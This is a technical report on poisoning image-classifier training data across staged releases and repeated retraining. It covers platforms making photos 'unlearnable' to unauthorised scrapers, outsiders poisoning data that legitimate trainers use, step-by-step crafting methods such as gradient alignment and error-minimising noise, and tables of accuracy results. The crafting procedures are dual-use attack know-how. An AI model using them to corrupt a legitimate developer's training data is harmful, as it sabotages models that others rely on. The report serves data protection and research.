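# Data poisoning across staged data releases and repeated retraining

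## Who releases, who poisons and who retrains

A photo-sharing platform publishes its users' new pictures every month. A competitor scrapes them, adds them to the ones it collected earlier and retrains an image-recognition model on the whole collection. The platform trains its own models on the same pictures and wants to keep that advantage, but its business requires it to keep showing them. It can change each picture slightly before publishing it, so that people don't notice the change but a model trained on the pictures performs poorly. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, proposed this for social media companies, which would keep the clean originals for their own training.

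Data poisoning means altering or inserting training data to change the resulting model. Most of the research concerns hostile uses. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the practice to a 2006 attack on software that generates signatures for computer worms. Formal models of poisoning usually describe a single exchange, in which one party poisons a dataset and another trains on it. When data arrive in instalments, the exchange repeats. Old poison stays in the trainer's collection as new poison arrives, and both sides can change their methods between batches.

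### Two sets of roles

The *publisher* releases data in batches, the *trainer* collects the released data and retrains a model on them, and the *poisoner* alters or inserts training data to change that model. The photo case is an example of *protective poisoning*, in which the publisher poisons its own data against a trainer it never authorised. In *hostile poisoning*, an outsider poisons data that a legitimate trainer will use. Vassilev and colleagues describe an industrial example in which plant operators often retrain their attack detector on recent sensor readings because the plant's normal behaviour drifts. An intruder can add false readings to that data so that the retrained detector misses the real attack later.

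| | Protective poisoning | Hostile poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A data owner, from a large platform to a single user | Websites, users or sensors that supply the trainer |
| Poisoner | The publisher itself | An outsider |
| Trainer | An unauthorised scraper | A legitimate developer |
| Poisoner's aim | A model too poor to be worth training | Poor accuracy, chosen mistakes or a hidden trigger |

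Papers use the words "attacker" and "defender" inconsistently. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) calls the protesting user who alters her own photos the "attacker" and the company that scrapes them the "defender". It follows the convention that whoever poisons is the attacker, though it notes that the trainer is the one who wants to breach the user's privacy. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes much the same situation but reverses the terms, calling the data owner the "defender".

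A publisher that poisons data to protect it may also want some trainers to succeed. In a scenario from *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), a company posts poisoned dash-cam footage on a public site and gives approved users a secret key to remove the poison. Everyone else has to train on the poisoned footage.

### What the poison is for

Vassilev and colleagues sort poisoning by its aim. *Availability poisoning*, which other authors call "indiscriminate", lowers a model's overall accuracy. *Targeted poisoning* makes the model misclassify a few chosen inputs. *Backdoor poisoning* trains the model to produce the poisoner's chosen output whenever an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. A backdoor therefore requires some control over both the training data and the inputs the finished model receives.

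Most protective poisoning is the kind that lowers a model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues rule out backdoors for this purpose because a backdoored model still performs well on clean data, which the publisher wants to prevent. Fowl and colleagues say that combining targeted attacks until the whole model fails is not feasible either. Face recognition is an intermediate case, because a user wants the model to fail on every future picture of one person and is not concerned with how well it recognises other people.

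A poisoner can inject new examples alongside the clean ones or perturb examples that would have been in the training set anyway. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider injection more realistic for an outsider, who would otherwise have to break into the trainer's database. A publisher controls its data until it releases them, so it can perturb every example in a batch, whereas an injector always leaves some clean data in the training set. Poisoners often leave the labels correct, which is called *clean-label* poisoning. For example, a perturbed photo of Anna still carries Anna's name.

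### One step, from release to test

A *step* is one release followed by one retraining or update. What each side can see and change varies during the step.

At release, a protective publisher has full access to its own data and chooses how to alter them. Huang and colleagues state that it does not see the rest of the trainer's data, cannot interfere with training and cannot modify the batch afterwards. The trainer may already know how the alterations work, because tools for altering photos are often public, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out, and a trainer can test them on its own pictures. A hostile outsider has less control than a publisher. It can post poisoned examples, and perhaps block other people's uploads and repost them later, but *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) assumes that it cannot directly set the date on which an example appears. For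 example, an attacker might get a doctored headline onto a news site but be unable to backdate it.

The trainer then collects the batch by copying it. If the publisher later deletes the picture from its site or alters it again with a better method, the trainer still has the old version. The trainer can also filter the batch or set it aside for later.

In practice, successive data releases overlap more than the monthly photo case suggests. In the web-crawl dumps behind *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), only about 30–40% of the addresses were new. The rest were revisits to known pages, which may or may not have changed. A trainer who keeps the duplicates will therefore get some old material again in each new batch, and a publisher who alters a page again may end up with two differently poisoned versions of it in the collection. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues,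 2025), a benchmark built from 114 monthly crawl dumps, removes near-duplicates within a month but by default not between months, because removing those might discard pages in which a few key facts had been updated.

When retraining, the trainer chooses the model, the training method and which of its stored batches to use, and the publisher sees none of these choices. Within one step the publisher has to move first, so Lu and colleagues describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader acts and a follower responds after seeing the leader's move. They also consider the reverse order. Over many steps, the publisher can change its method for the next batch, but the trainer can apply a new method to every batch it has ever stored. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues build a repeated version of the game on this asymmetry.

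Finally, someone evaluates the model on clean test data, which nobody has poisoned. For face recognition, this data represents the photos that a stalker, a security camera or the police might take, which the user cannot alter. The trainer can run this test if it has trustworthy examples, and Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals a large loss of accuracy. The publisher generally cannot run it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues expect users to have no access to the trainer's model, so users cannot tell whether their poison worked.

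Some researchers use one fixed test set for the whole sequence. Wang and Feizi instead test each month's model on the following month's headlines. This is closer to how a deployed model is used, but changes in the news can then lower accuracy even without poisoning.

### Three retraining rules

How much an old batch matters depends on what the trainer does with it at the next step.

*Retraining from scratch* means training a new model at each step on all the data collected so far. Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, call this the full-history approach, and *Adaptive Learning Strategies for AoA-Based Outdoor Localization* (2026) calls it "cumulative retraining". Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *TiC-CLIP*, described retraining from scratch as then standard practice for large image-and-text models.

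*Retraining on a recent window* also produces a new model each time, but only from the latest data. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) divides each cycle into three steps: appending the new batch to a buffer, trimming the buffer to its maximum size, and refitting the model on what remains. A poisoned batch leaves the training data once the window moves past it.

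*Incremental updating* continues training the previous model, using only the new batch. The effects of old batches on the model's parameters remain until later training overwrites them.

Trainers also mix these rules. *When to Retrain* (2026) includes systems that receive small continual updates and an occasional full retraining. Trainers who update incrementally also commonly use *replay*, blending some old data into each update so that the model does not forget it. In the replay scheme of Li and colleagues, a share $\alpha$ of each month's training budget goes to the current month's data, and the earlier months split the rest equally. With $\alpha = 1/2$, each of the twelve earlier months supplies one twenty-fourth of the data in month 13. If one of those months was fully poisoned and everything else was clean, about 4% of the month-13 update is poisoned even though the poisoner has stopped.

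Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues distinguish periodic retraining from retraining triggered by a drift detector, a program that checks whether incoming data still resemble the training data. With triggered retraining, several releases may accumulate before the trainer acts on any of them, and those releases then count as one step.

### Notation for the sequence

Let $n_t$ be the number of examples in release $t$, and $p_t$ the share of them that is poisoned. Let $n_0$ be the number of clean examples the trainer had before the first release. The *cumulative poison fraction* after step $t$ is the share of everything collected so far that is poisoned:

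$$P_t = \frac{p_1 n_1 + p_2 n_2 + \dots + p_t n_t}{n_0 + n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_t}$$

$A_t$ is the model's accuracy on clean test data after step $t$.

Suppose the competitor starts with 10,000 clean photos and the platform releases 5,000 a month, all of them poisoned. If the competitor retrains on everything it has collected, the poisoned share $P_t$ is one third after the first step, one half after the second and two thirds after the fourth, and it keeps rising without ever reaching 1. If the competitor trains only on the two latest releases, its training set is wholly poisoned from the second step onwards. If it updates incrementally, every update is wholly poisoned, although the model it started from had learned from 10,000 clean photos. The platform behaves identically in all three cases, so the poisoned share means little without knowing the retraining rule.

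Published figures also need care because Lu and colleagues express poison as a fraction of the clean training set, not of the total. In their terms, a 25% budget adds 25 poisoned examples to every 100 clean ones, so 20% of the total is poisoned.

A low $A_t$ must also be judged against a baseline, and the natural one is the accuracy the trainer would get from its clean data alone. The result is *denial* if the poisoned releases add nothing to that accuracy, and *harm* if they lower it. A platform guarding its photos may be content with denial, because its competitor has then gained nothing by scraping. A poisoner who wants to spoil a working model needs harm. Denial is easy to mistake for harm when every training example is poisoned. A trainer with no clean data could only have guessed, so a model reduced to guessing is a case of denial, even if its accuracy is far below that of a model trained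 on clean versions of the same pictures.

### Crafting and timing

The poisoner usually cannot see the model it wants to affect, so it trains or borrows a stand-in, called a *surrogate model*, and designs the poison against that, hoping the effect will transfer to the trainer's model. The quality of the surrogate depends on what the poisoner knows about the trainer's system. Vassilev and colleagues call this knowledge white-box when the poisoner knows the whole system, including its training data, black-box when it knows little or nothing, and gray-box for anything in between, such as knowing the type of model but not its parameters.

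The *perturbation bound* is the largest change the poisoner allows itself to make to any pixel. Image files commonly store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. Huang and colleagues consider changes of that size invisible to people. Papers commonly write the bound as $\epsilon$, but Lu and colleagues use the same letter for the amount of poison. The perturbation bound does not limit how many pictures the poisoner changes.

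Two further measures, both from Wang and Feizi, describe when the poisoning took place. *Earliness* is how long before training the poisoning began, and *duration* is how long it lasted, from the first poisoned example to the last. Both counts include the period in which the poisoning began. If a trainer collects data for twelve months and then trains, and an outsider poisons months 9 and 10, the earliness is four months and the duration two. If the outsider instead poisons only months 3 and 10, the earliness is ten months and the duration eight, even though the number of poisoned months is the same. Neither measure depends on how many examples the outsider poisoned. This makes them useful for the defence Wang and Feizi propose, because an outsider can often post a thousand examples as easily as ten but cannot backdate the start of the poisoning. For a protective publisher that has poisoned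 every release from the first, both measures equal the number of periods since it began publishing.

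## How a publisher poisons each batch before releasing it

Before each release, the publisher has to choose a small change to every picture so that a model it will never see does badly on unaltered pictures. In 2021 Fowl and colleagues wrote this as two nested problems. A *loss* is a number that grows as a model's predictions get worse, and training means adjusting the model's parameters to make the loss smaller. Let $x_i$ be a picture in the batch, $y_i$ its label and $\Delta_i$ the change the publisher makes to it. Let $F(x;\theta)$ be the prediction of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The publisher wants

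$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta(\Delta)),y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),y_i)$$

The part after "where" describes the trainer, which looks for the parameters that best fit the altered pictures. The part before it describes the publisher, which tries to maximize those parameters' loss on clean pictures from the same source $\mathcal{D}$ while keeping its alterations within the perturbation bound $\epsilon$.

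Nobody can solve this problem directly for a deep network. To learn how a small adjustment to one picture affects the final model, the publisher would have to trace the effect back through every update of a complete training run, then repeat the process after each adjustment. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) still calls the full problem intractable and simulates a few training updates instead, while *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) tests approximations that need less computation. The methods below differ mainly in what they substitute for the publisher's half of the problem.

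### Gradient alignment

A *gradient* measures how much a slight change in each parameter would change the loss, and training repeatedly uses it to move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Fowl and colleagues borrowed an idea from Witches' Brew, an earlier attack on a few chosen images. They alter the training images so that the updates that fit the model to them also make it worse on the clean versions.

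To define "worse" they use the *reverse cross-entropy* loss. If $q$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label, the ordinary cross-entropy loss is $-\log q$ and the reverse version is

$$\mathcal{L}' = -\log(1-q)$$

When the surrogate gives the correct label probability $q = 0.99$, the ordinary loss is about 0.01 and the reverse loss about 4.6. Lowering the reverse loss pushes that probability down. Flipping the sign of the ordinary loss and minimizing the result would also push it down, but the slope with respect to the model's score for the correct label would have size $1-q$, which is close to zero when the model is confident. The slope of the reverse loss is $q$. A well-trained surrogate is confident about most of its training pictures, so the reverse loss gives the publisher a much larger slope to follow.

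The publisher then compares two gradients, both taken at the surrogate's parameters $\theta$. The *target gradient* $g' = \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}'(F(x_i;\theta),y_i)$ comes from the reverse loss on the clean pictures. The *crafting gradient* $g(\Delta) = \nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}(F(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),y_i)$ comes from ordinary training on the altered ones. The alignment loss is

$$\mathcal{A}(\Delta,\theta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g', g(\Delta)\rangle}{\|g'\|\,\|g(\Delta)\|}$$

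The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $\mathcal{A}$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed. The crafting procedure makes it as small as possible:

1. The publisher trains a surrogate on clean pictures and then leaves its parameters fixed.
2. It computes the target gradient once.
3. It gives every picture a random perturbation within the bound.
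4. It applies random changes such as a trainer might use in training (*data augmentation*) to the perturbed pictures and computes $\mathcal{A}$.
5. It moves every pixel a little in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{A}$. The update rule, signed Adam, uses only the sign of each pixel's update and ignores its size.
6. It cuts back any change that exceeds the bound, and returns to point 4 until it has made 240 updates.
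7. It starts again from point 3 with new random perturbations, eight times in all, and keeps the set with the lowest $\mathcal{A}$.

The labels stay correct. The weak point is that the publisher aligns the gradients at one setting of the parameters, the surrogate's, while the trainer's model starts from random parameters and passes through many other settings. Fowl and colleagues hope the alignment carries over to those settings, and only experiments can show how far it does.

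### One large release

Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 classes. They altered every training picture, trained a new ResNet-18 (a common image-recognition network) on the result, and measured its accuracy on clean pictures. Accuracy fell from 65.70% without poison to 37.58% at a bound of 8/255 and 27.49% at 16/255. That is a large loss for a competitor, but random guessing would be right only 0.1% of the time, so the model still learned a good deal from the poisoned pictures.

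Because memory was limited, Fowl and colleagues crafted this poison in batches of 25,000 images, with a new target gradient for each batch. Their surrogate model, however, had already been trained on the whole clean dataset. Each batch took just under 17 hours, so a million images would take about four weeks on the same hardware.

CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, takes less computation to poison. On four graphics cards, the surrogate took 12.5 minutes to train and each of the eight restarts took 140 minutes, for a total of nearly 19 hours. At 8/255, alignment cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.16% to 36.83%. Random noise of the same size cut it only to 90.52%, and TensorClog, an earlier method designed to make the training gradients vanish, to 84.24%. The poison also transferred to five architectures trained with a recipe the publisher had not used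 in crafting it. At 8/255 their accuracy was between 48% and 56%, compared with 91–94% when trained on clean data.

Fowl and colleagues also tried to weaken their own poison. In a run where the undefended model scored 44.82%, adding random noise during training raised accuracy only to 48.36%. Clipping the gradients and adding noise to them left it at 44.18%, and blurring the pictures lowered it to 24.26%. Making the changes harder to see weakened the poison more. A penalty that kept the pictures structurally similar to the originals raised accuracy to 51.09%, and a penalty on the overall size of the changes raised it to 69.8%.

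Face recognition was harder to spoil. The trainer learns facial features from altered photos of 8,806 people, then identifies 1,000 other people by comparing their features with clean reference photos. Identification accuracy fell from 91.02% to 85.54% with a bound of 8/255, and to 61.53% with a bound of 16/255. Crafting the poison on a larger surrogate, a ResNet-50, lowered accuracy to 79.53% at the smaller bound, so the quality of the surrogate affects the protection even when data are plentiful.

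### Batches of 5,000 and 2,500 pictures

A publisher that releases its data in stages may start with too few pictures to train a good surrogate, and it has to alter each picture before later ones exist. Neither problem arose in the ImageNet test. Fowl and colleagues examined both on CIFAR-10.

In the first experiment, the surrogate was still trained on all the data, but the target gradient was estimated from a random tenth of it. With perturbations limited to 8/255, protection weakened for four of the five architectures. A ResNet-18's accuracy rose only slightly, from 55.34% to 56.65%, while a GoogLeNet's rose by seven points. At 16/255, the poison made from the smaller sample was stronger for all five. An approximate target gradient therefore seems good enough if the surrogate is good.

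In the harder test, the surrogate also learned from only 10% or 5% of the pictures, and the target gradient came from the same subset. Fowl and colleagues treat this as equivalent to dividing the data into parts and poisoning each part as if it were a separate dataset. In this report's terms, that means ten releases of 5,000 pictures or twenty of 2,500. The trainer's accuracy on clean pictures was as follows.

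| Pictures behind each surrogate | Releases needed for all 50,000 | Crafted jointly | Crafted independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 46.66% | not reported |
| 5,000 | 10 | 44.09% | 36.42% |
| 2,500 | 20 | 74.64% | 59.59% |

The poison works about as well with 5,000 pictures as with 50,000. The 2.6-point gap may be due to chance, since the table gives no margins of error. Halving the batch to 2,500 makes a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Under joint crafting, the trainer gains 30 points and much of the protection is lost.

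Fowl and colleagues expected a drop because a surrogate trained on little data is a poor model, so the direction that would damage it is a poor guide to the direction that would damage the trainer's model. With 2,500 pictures, the surrogate has only 250 per class. They also trained the surrogate for longer to keep the number of updates similar, so at 5,000 pictures it went over each one ten times as often. Such a model tends to memorise its pictures, and a target gradient taken from it reflects their peculiarities more than what the classes have in common. This doesn't explain why the damage appears so suddenly between 5,000 and 2,500. The surrogates at 5,000 were also poorer than the full one, but they do not give the accuracies. If each part has its own surrogate, smaller parts would also mean more surrogates, and twenty differently made patterns may reinforce one another less than ten.

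So 5,000 pictures is the smallest batch with good evidence behind it, and that evidence is for small pictures in ten classes. A collection with a hundred classes might well need more. The limit applies more to the data used to train the surrogate than to the size of the release. A publisher keeps its clean originals, so one that releases 2,500 pictures a month has 5,000 to train a surrogate on by the second month. Fowl and colleagues did not test this pooling. If it works, only the early releases are weak, but the publisher cannot strengthen them after the trainer has copied them.

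Figures like these are comparable only within one table. With a perturbation bound of 8/255 and a ResNet-18 as both the crafting and the victim network, the same method gives 36.83%, 44.82% and 55.34% in three of Fowl and colleagues' own comparisons. The last used a different training recipe, and they do not explain the gap between the other two. They also do not state the perturbation bound for the batch results. The similarity between the 36.42% from independent crafting and the 36.83% from the main test therefore does not show that crafting in small batches is equally effective.

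These experiments also don't test a real sequence of releases. The trainer waits until it has all 50,000 pictures and trains once, with no clean data from before the first release. The table therefore shows whether poison made in parts works once assembled, but not the path $A_1, A_2, \dots$ of accuracy after each release.

### Crafting pictures one at a time

The right-hand column of that table covers a platform that must alter each photo as soon as a user uploads it, without waiting for a batch to fill up. The alignment loss seems to make this impossible because its denominator contains $\|g(\Delta)\|$, the length of the crafting gradient summed over the whole batch, so each photo's perturbation depends on all the others.

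Fowl and colleagues' solution is to treat that length as a constant when they compute the updates. Each picture's update then depends only on its own gradient and the fixed target gradient, and users' devices could even do the work separately. They also prove a proposition about when this makes no difference. Let $u$ be the target gradient scaled to length 1, $g_j$ the crafting gradient of picture $j$ alone, and $\Delta_j^*$ the change to one of its pixels. The condition, which must hold everywhere within the perturbation bound, is

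$$\left|\frac{\partial \|g(\Delta)\|}{\partial \Delta_j^*}\right| < \left|\frac{\partial \langle u, g_j\rangle}{\partial \Delta_j^*}\right|$$

The left side measures how much the pixel affects the length of the whole batch's gradient. The right side measures how much it affects the picture's own agreement with the target. Ignoring the length removes one term from the pixel's update. If that term is smaller than the one that remains, removing it can't change the sign, and the procedure uses nothing but the sign. Joint and independent crafting then produce the same change to that pixel. (Fowl and colleagues state the condition for a target gradient of any length, but their proof drops a factor of that length. Scaling it to 1 repairs this at no cost, since a cosine does not depend on length.)

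The proposition implies that the poison should be identical, but in the experiment independent crafting did better by 8 points at 5,000 pictures and by 15 at 2,500. Either the condition fails for many pixels or results vary a lot from run to run, and Fowl and colleagues did not check which. The table does support the practical point that a platform loses nothing by altering pictures one by one, though it still needs a surrogate and a target gradient beforehand. Independent crafting is also far weaker at 2,500 pictures than at 5,000.

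### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues approached the problem from the opposite side in 2021. A model learns most from examples it gets wrong. If the publisher alters a picture so that the model already gets it right, the loss is close to zero and training on the picture changes very little. They call such pictures "unlearnable examples" and the alteration *error-minimising noise*. In place of two opposed aims, the surrogate and the noise now share one:

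$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta),y)\Big]$$

On CIFAR-10, the publisher trains the surrogate for 10 mini-batches on the pictures with their current noise. It then adjusts the noise on each picture in 20 small steps that lower the loss, cutting back any noise that exceeds the bound. It repeats this cycle until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy pictures. The surrogate must not train too long between adjustments, because the noise has to be an easier way to lower the loss than the pictures' real content.

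The noise comes in two forms. *Sample-wise* noise is different for every picture, and Huang and colleagues made it from the entire training set. *Class-wise* noise is a single pattern for each class, which they made from 20% of the pictures and then added to all of them. At 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the result scored 19.93% with sample-wise noise and 16.42% with class-wise noise, compared with about 95% when trained on clean pictures and 10% for guessing. Making the noise took roughly 60% as long as an ordinary training run for the sample-wise form and 10% for the class-wise form.

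The class-wise form suits staged release because, once the publisher has a pattern for "ship", no further computation is needed to add it to each new picture of a ship. In this test 10,000 pictures were enough to make the patterns, though Huang and colleagues did not look for the smallest number that works. A new publisher without data of its own can make the patterns from someone else's pictures. Huang and colleagues made patterns on ImageNet, matched its classes to those of CIFAR-10 by appearance (zebra for horse, ox for deer), and still reduced accuracy to around 10%. In a face-recognition test they used photos of 100 celebrities to make noise for 50 other people, and the finished system recognised those 50 in only 16% of their clean photos.

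A publisher who releases data repeatedly must choose whether to keep the same noise patterns or make new ones each time. Huang and colleagues made two sets of class-wise noise and gave each picture one or the other at random, partly to imitate a publisher who replaces a set that has become known. Using two sets instead of one raised the trained model's accuracy from 16.42% to 25.41%, or from 22.89% to 56.20% when the trainer also applied a strong form of automatic augmentation. Making new noise for every release may therefore weaken the protection of the whole collection. Keeping the old patterns is also risky. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* that a trainer can recover a class-wise pattern by averaging the pictures in a class.

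### Noise without a surrogate

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' own method avoids both the averaging problem and the surrogate. An *autoregressive process* produces a series of numbers in which each is a fixed weighted sum of the ones before it. For each class and each colour channel, the publisher draws a set of weights at random and rejects any set that behaves too much like an earlier one. To make noise for a picture it fills the first two rows and columns of a grid with random numbers. It then slides a window of three by three cells across the grid. Eight of the cells already hold values $v_1,\dots,v_8$, and the publisher computes the ninth:

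$$v_9 = \beta_1 v_8 + \beta_2 v_7 + \dots + \beta_8 v_1$$

When the grid is full, the publisher discards the random rows and columns, scales the rest to the permitted size and adds it to the picture. Two pictures of the same class get different noise from the same rule because their starting numbers differ.

The rule is easy for a neural network to detect. A small filter made of the eight weights and a final −1 gives exactly zero everywhere on that class's noise. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, consist largely of sliding filters like this one. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a three-layer network by hand that sorts the noise perfectly. During training, a model learns the rule before it learns to recognize ships.

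On CIFAR-10, this noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.62% to 11.75%, close to guessing. The same set of processes reduced accuracy to 11.65% on STL-10, another ten-class picture set, and to 6.77% on photos of house numbers. In the same comparison, error-minimising noise gave 26.94% on CIFAR-10. The size limit was of a different kind, capping the square root of the summed squared changes at 1, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, this allows a change of about 4.6/255 per value, though single pixels may change by more than 8/255.

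To poison a picture, the publisher needs only its label and the weights for its class, so a batch can be as small as one picture. Relying on labels is a limitation, because the publisher has to guess how the trainer will sort the pictures into classes and needs new weights for any class that first appears in a later release.

### Methods of 2025 and 2026

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, list the amount of computation needed to craft the noise among the field's open problems, and some recent work has sharply reduced it. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, replace the deep surrogate with a single linear layer, one of the simplest image classifiers. The publisher fits this layer to clean pictures, then shapes the noise so that the layer can predict the label from the noise alone and can extract little from the picture underneath.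 The noise is again bounded by 8/255.

They also compared their method with older ones on CIFAR-10, using one training recipe and each method's original limit on noise size. Models trained on clean data reached 91.45% accuracy, compared with 24.82% for error-minimising noise, 17.57% for autoregressive noise and 12.87% for their own method. Their method took 41 seconds to generate noise for all 50,000 pictures, while error-minimising noise took about 27 minutes. Autoregressive noise took over four hours, although its inventors describe it as fast. That is still only about 0.3 seconds per picture, or 25 minutes a month for a publisher releasing 5,000 pictures.

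The success of such a crude surrogate is also relevant to the minimum batch size. Gradient alignment failed at 2,500 pictures, probably because the surrogate was poor. If a linear layer is good enough to craft strong noise, a poor surrogate may hurt methods that plant an easy pattern less than it hurts methods that need an accurate gradient. This is a conjecture, because Liu and colleagues crafted their noise on full training sets.

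Other recent methods do the heavy computation before the first release. In *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* (2025), the publisher trains a *generator*, a network that takes a picture and returns its protected version in one pass. The publisher needs surrogates only while training the generator. These surrogates cover several vision tasks, so the publisher relies less on guessing what the trainer will use the pictures for. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) also trains a generator against a surrogate, and aims to spread the noise over both coarse and fine detail. With either method, the publisher can again protect a batch as small as one picture, provided it had suitable pictures to train the generator on.

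Some newer methods still use surrogates. *DiffUE* (2026) uses Huang and colleagues' partly trained surrogate and error threshold, but adds the noise to a compressed description of the picture's content. A diffusion model then generates the protected picture from that description. Publishers have also turned to more elaborate crafting because some trainers start from a pretrained model. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* that both error-minimising and autoregressive noise are less effective when the trainer freezes a pretrained model's early layers, and they use a reference model to craft noise that passes through those layers.

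*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses the surrogate to calculate an upper bound on the accuracy a model can reach, because a publisher cannot test the trainer's model. The bound holds with high probability, but only for models whose parameters are close enough to the surrogate's, and the trainer's model need not be one of them.

| Method | Surrogate | What the publisher needs before the first release | Can it alter a new picture on its own? |
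|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | Yes, trained on clean pictures | About 5,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test | Yes, with the surrogate and target gradient ready |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | Yes, trained alongside the noise | A set of pictures to alternate over | Not in the original procedure |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | Yes, trained alongside the noise | Examples of each class, its own or borrowed | Yes, by adding the class's pattern |
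| Autoregressive | No | Labels and a set of weights per class | Yes |
| Linear surrogate | Yes, one linear layer | Clean pictures to fit the layer | Yes, once the layer is fitted |
| Trained generator | Only while training the generator | Pictures to train the generator on | Yes, in one pass |

A publisher that starts with a few hundred pictures would struggle to use gradient alignment unless it can borrow a surrogate model trained on similar data. But it could use autoregressive noise to protect even the first picture it posts.

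## How accuracy changes when the trainer retrains on all the data collected so far

There seems to be no published experiment in which a publisher releases a series of poisoned batches and accuracy is measured each time the trainer retrains. Fowl and colleagues motivated gradient alignment with companies that "continually release data". Three months later, in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) objected to error-minimising noise because crafting it requires the entire training set at once, whereas social media companies acquire their data sequentially. But both papers measure accuracy after a single training run.

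The accuracy curve has to be assembled from *mixture experiments*, in which researchers poison a chosen share of a dataset, train one model on it and test the model on clean data. This works when the trainer retrains from scratch, because nothing carries over from the old model. Apart from chance, accuracy after step $t$ then depends only on what the collection contains at that point, so a mixture experiment with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples gives one point on the curve.

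### How fast the poisoned share grows

Suppose every release contains $n$ examples, the trainer had no data beforehand, and the publisher poisons a share $p$ of each release from release $s$ onwards. After $t$ releases the trainer holds $tn$ examples. Of those releases, $t-s+1$ contributed $pn$ poisoned examples each, so the cumulative poison fraction is

$$P_t = \frac{pn\,(t-s+1)}{nt} = \frac{p\,(t-s+1)}{t}$$

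The batch size cancels out. The fraction climbs towards $p$ but never reaches it if even one early release was clean.

In this example, each release has 5,000 pictures, the first two releases are clean, and all later ones are fully poisoned. The last column of the table is for a trainer who keeps only the four latest releases.

| Releases so far | Clean pictures collected | Poisoned pictures collected | Poisoned share, full collection | Poisoned share, last four releases |
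|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 67% | 100% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 80% | 100% |
| 40 | 10,000 | 190,000 | 95% | 100% |

The poisoned share of the full collection rises quickly at first and then almost stops rising. The fourth release adds 17 percentage points, while the fortieth adds about 0.1. If every new release is fully poisoned, the total number of releases must double each time the clean share halves, so a publisher who releases monthly needs more than three years to raise the poisoned share from 0% to 95%.

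Changing the size of each release doesn't change the number of poisoned pictures needed. If the trainer holds $C$ clean pictures, reaching a poisoned share of $f$ takes $Cf/(1-f)$ poisoned ones. For 10,000 clean pictures and a share of 95%, that is 190,000, whether they arrive in 19 releases of 10,000 or 76 releases of 2,500. Partly poisoned releases require even more poisoned pictures, because their clean pictures add to the trainer's stock. A publisher who poisons 90% of each release can never push the share above 90%.

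### Order and retraining frequency

When the trainer retrains from scratch, the order of the releases does not affect the final model, because training shuffles all the collected data. Ten releases give the same training set whether the two clean batches come first and second or fifth and ninth. The order does affect the accuracy of the earlier models. The trainer has a usable model from the start if the clean releases come first, but otherwise has to wait for one.

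Retraining less often doesn't change the accuracy curve either. A trainer who retrains after every fourth release gets the same models at releases four, eight and twelve as one who retrains after every release, because each model is trained from scratch and damage to one doesn't carry over to the next. Retraining less often produces fewer models and keeps each in use for longer, which delays any harm from new poison and any benefit from new clean data.

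Both conclusions fail for a trainer who keeps only recent data. Discarding old data here removes the only clean pictures the trainer has, although it is normally a sensible way to keep up with a changing world. If an outsider poisons a few releases and then stops, discarding old data helps because it eventually removes the poison, whereas a full collection keeps the poison permanently, in a shrinking proportion. Retraining frequency can matter too. A trainer who keeps only the latest two releases and retrains after every fourth one never trains on half of the releases, so poison in those has no effect.

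### The floor under accuracy

The poisoned share alone is not enough to tell whether the poison achieves denial or harm. That requires comparing two training runs, one on the clean data alone and one on the clean and poisoned data together. A third run, on the same data with nothing poisoned, shows how much the trainer would have gained from honest releases. Many published figures compare only the second and third runs, so readers can't tell whether the poison damaged the model or only left it with less to learn from.

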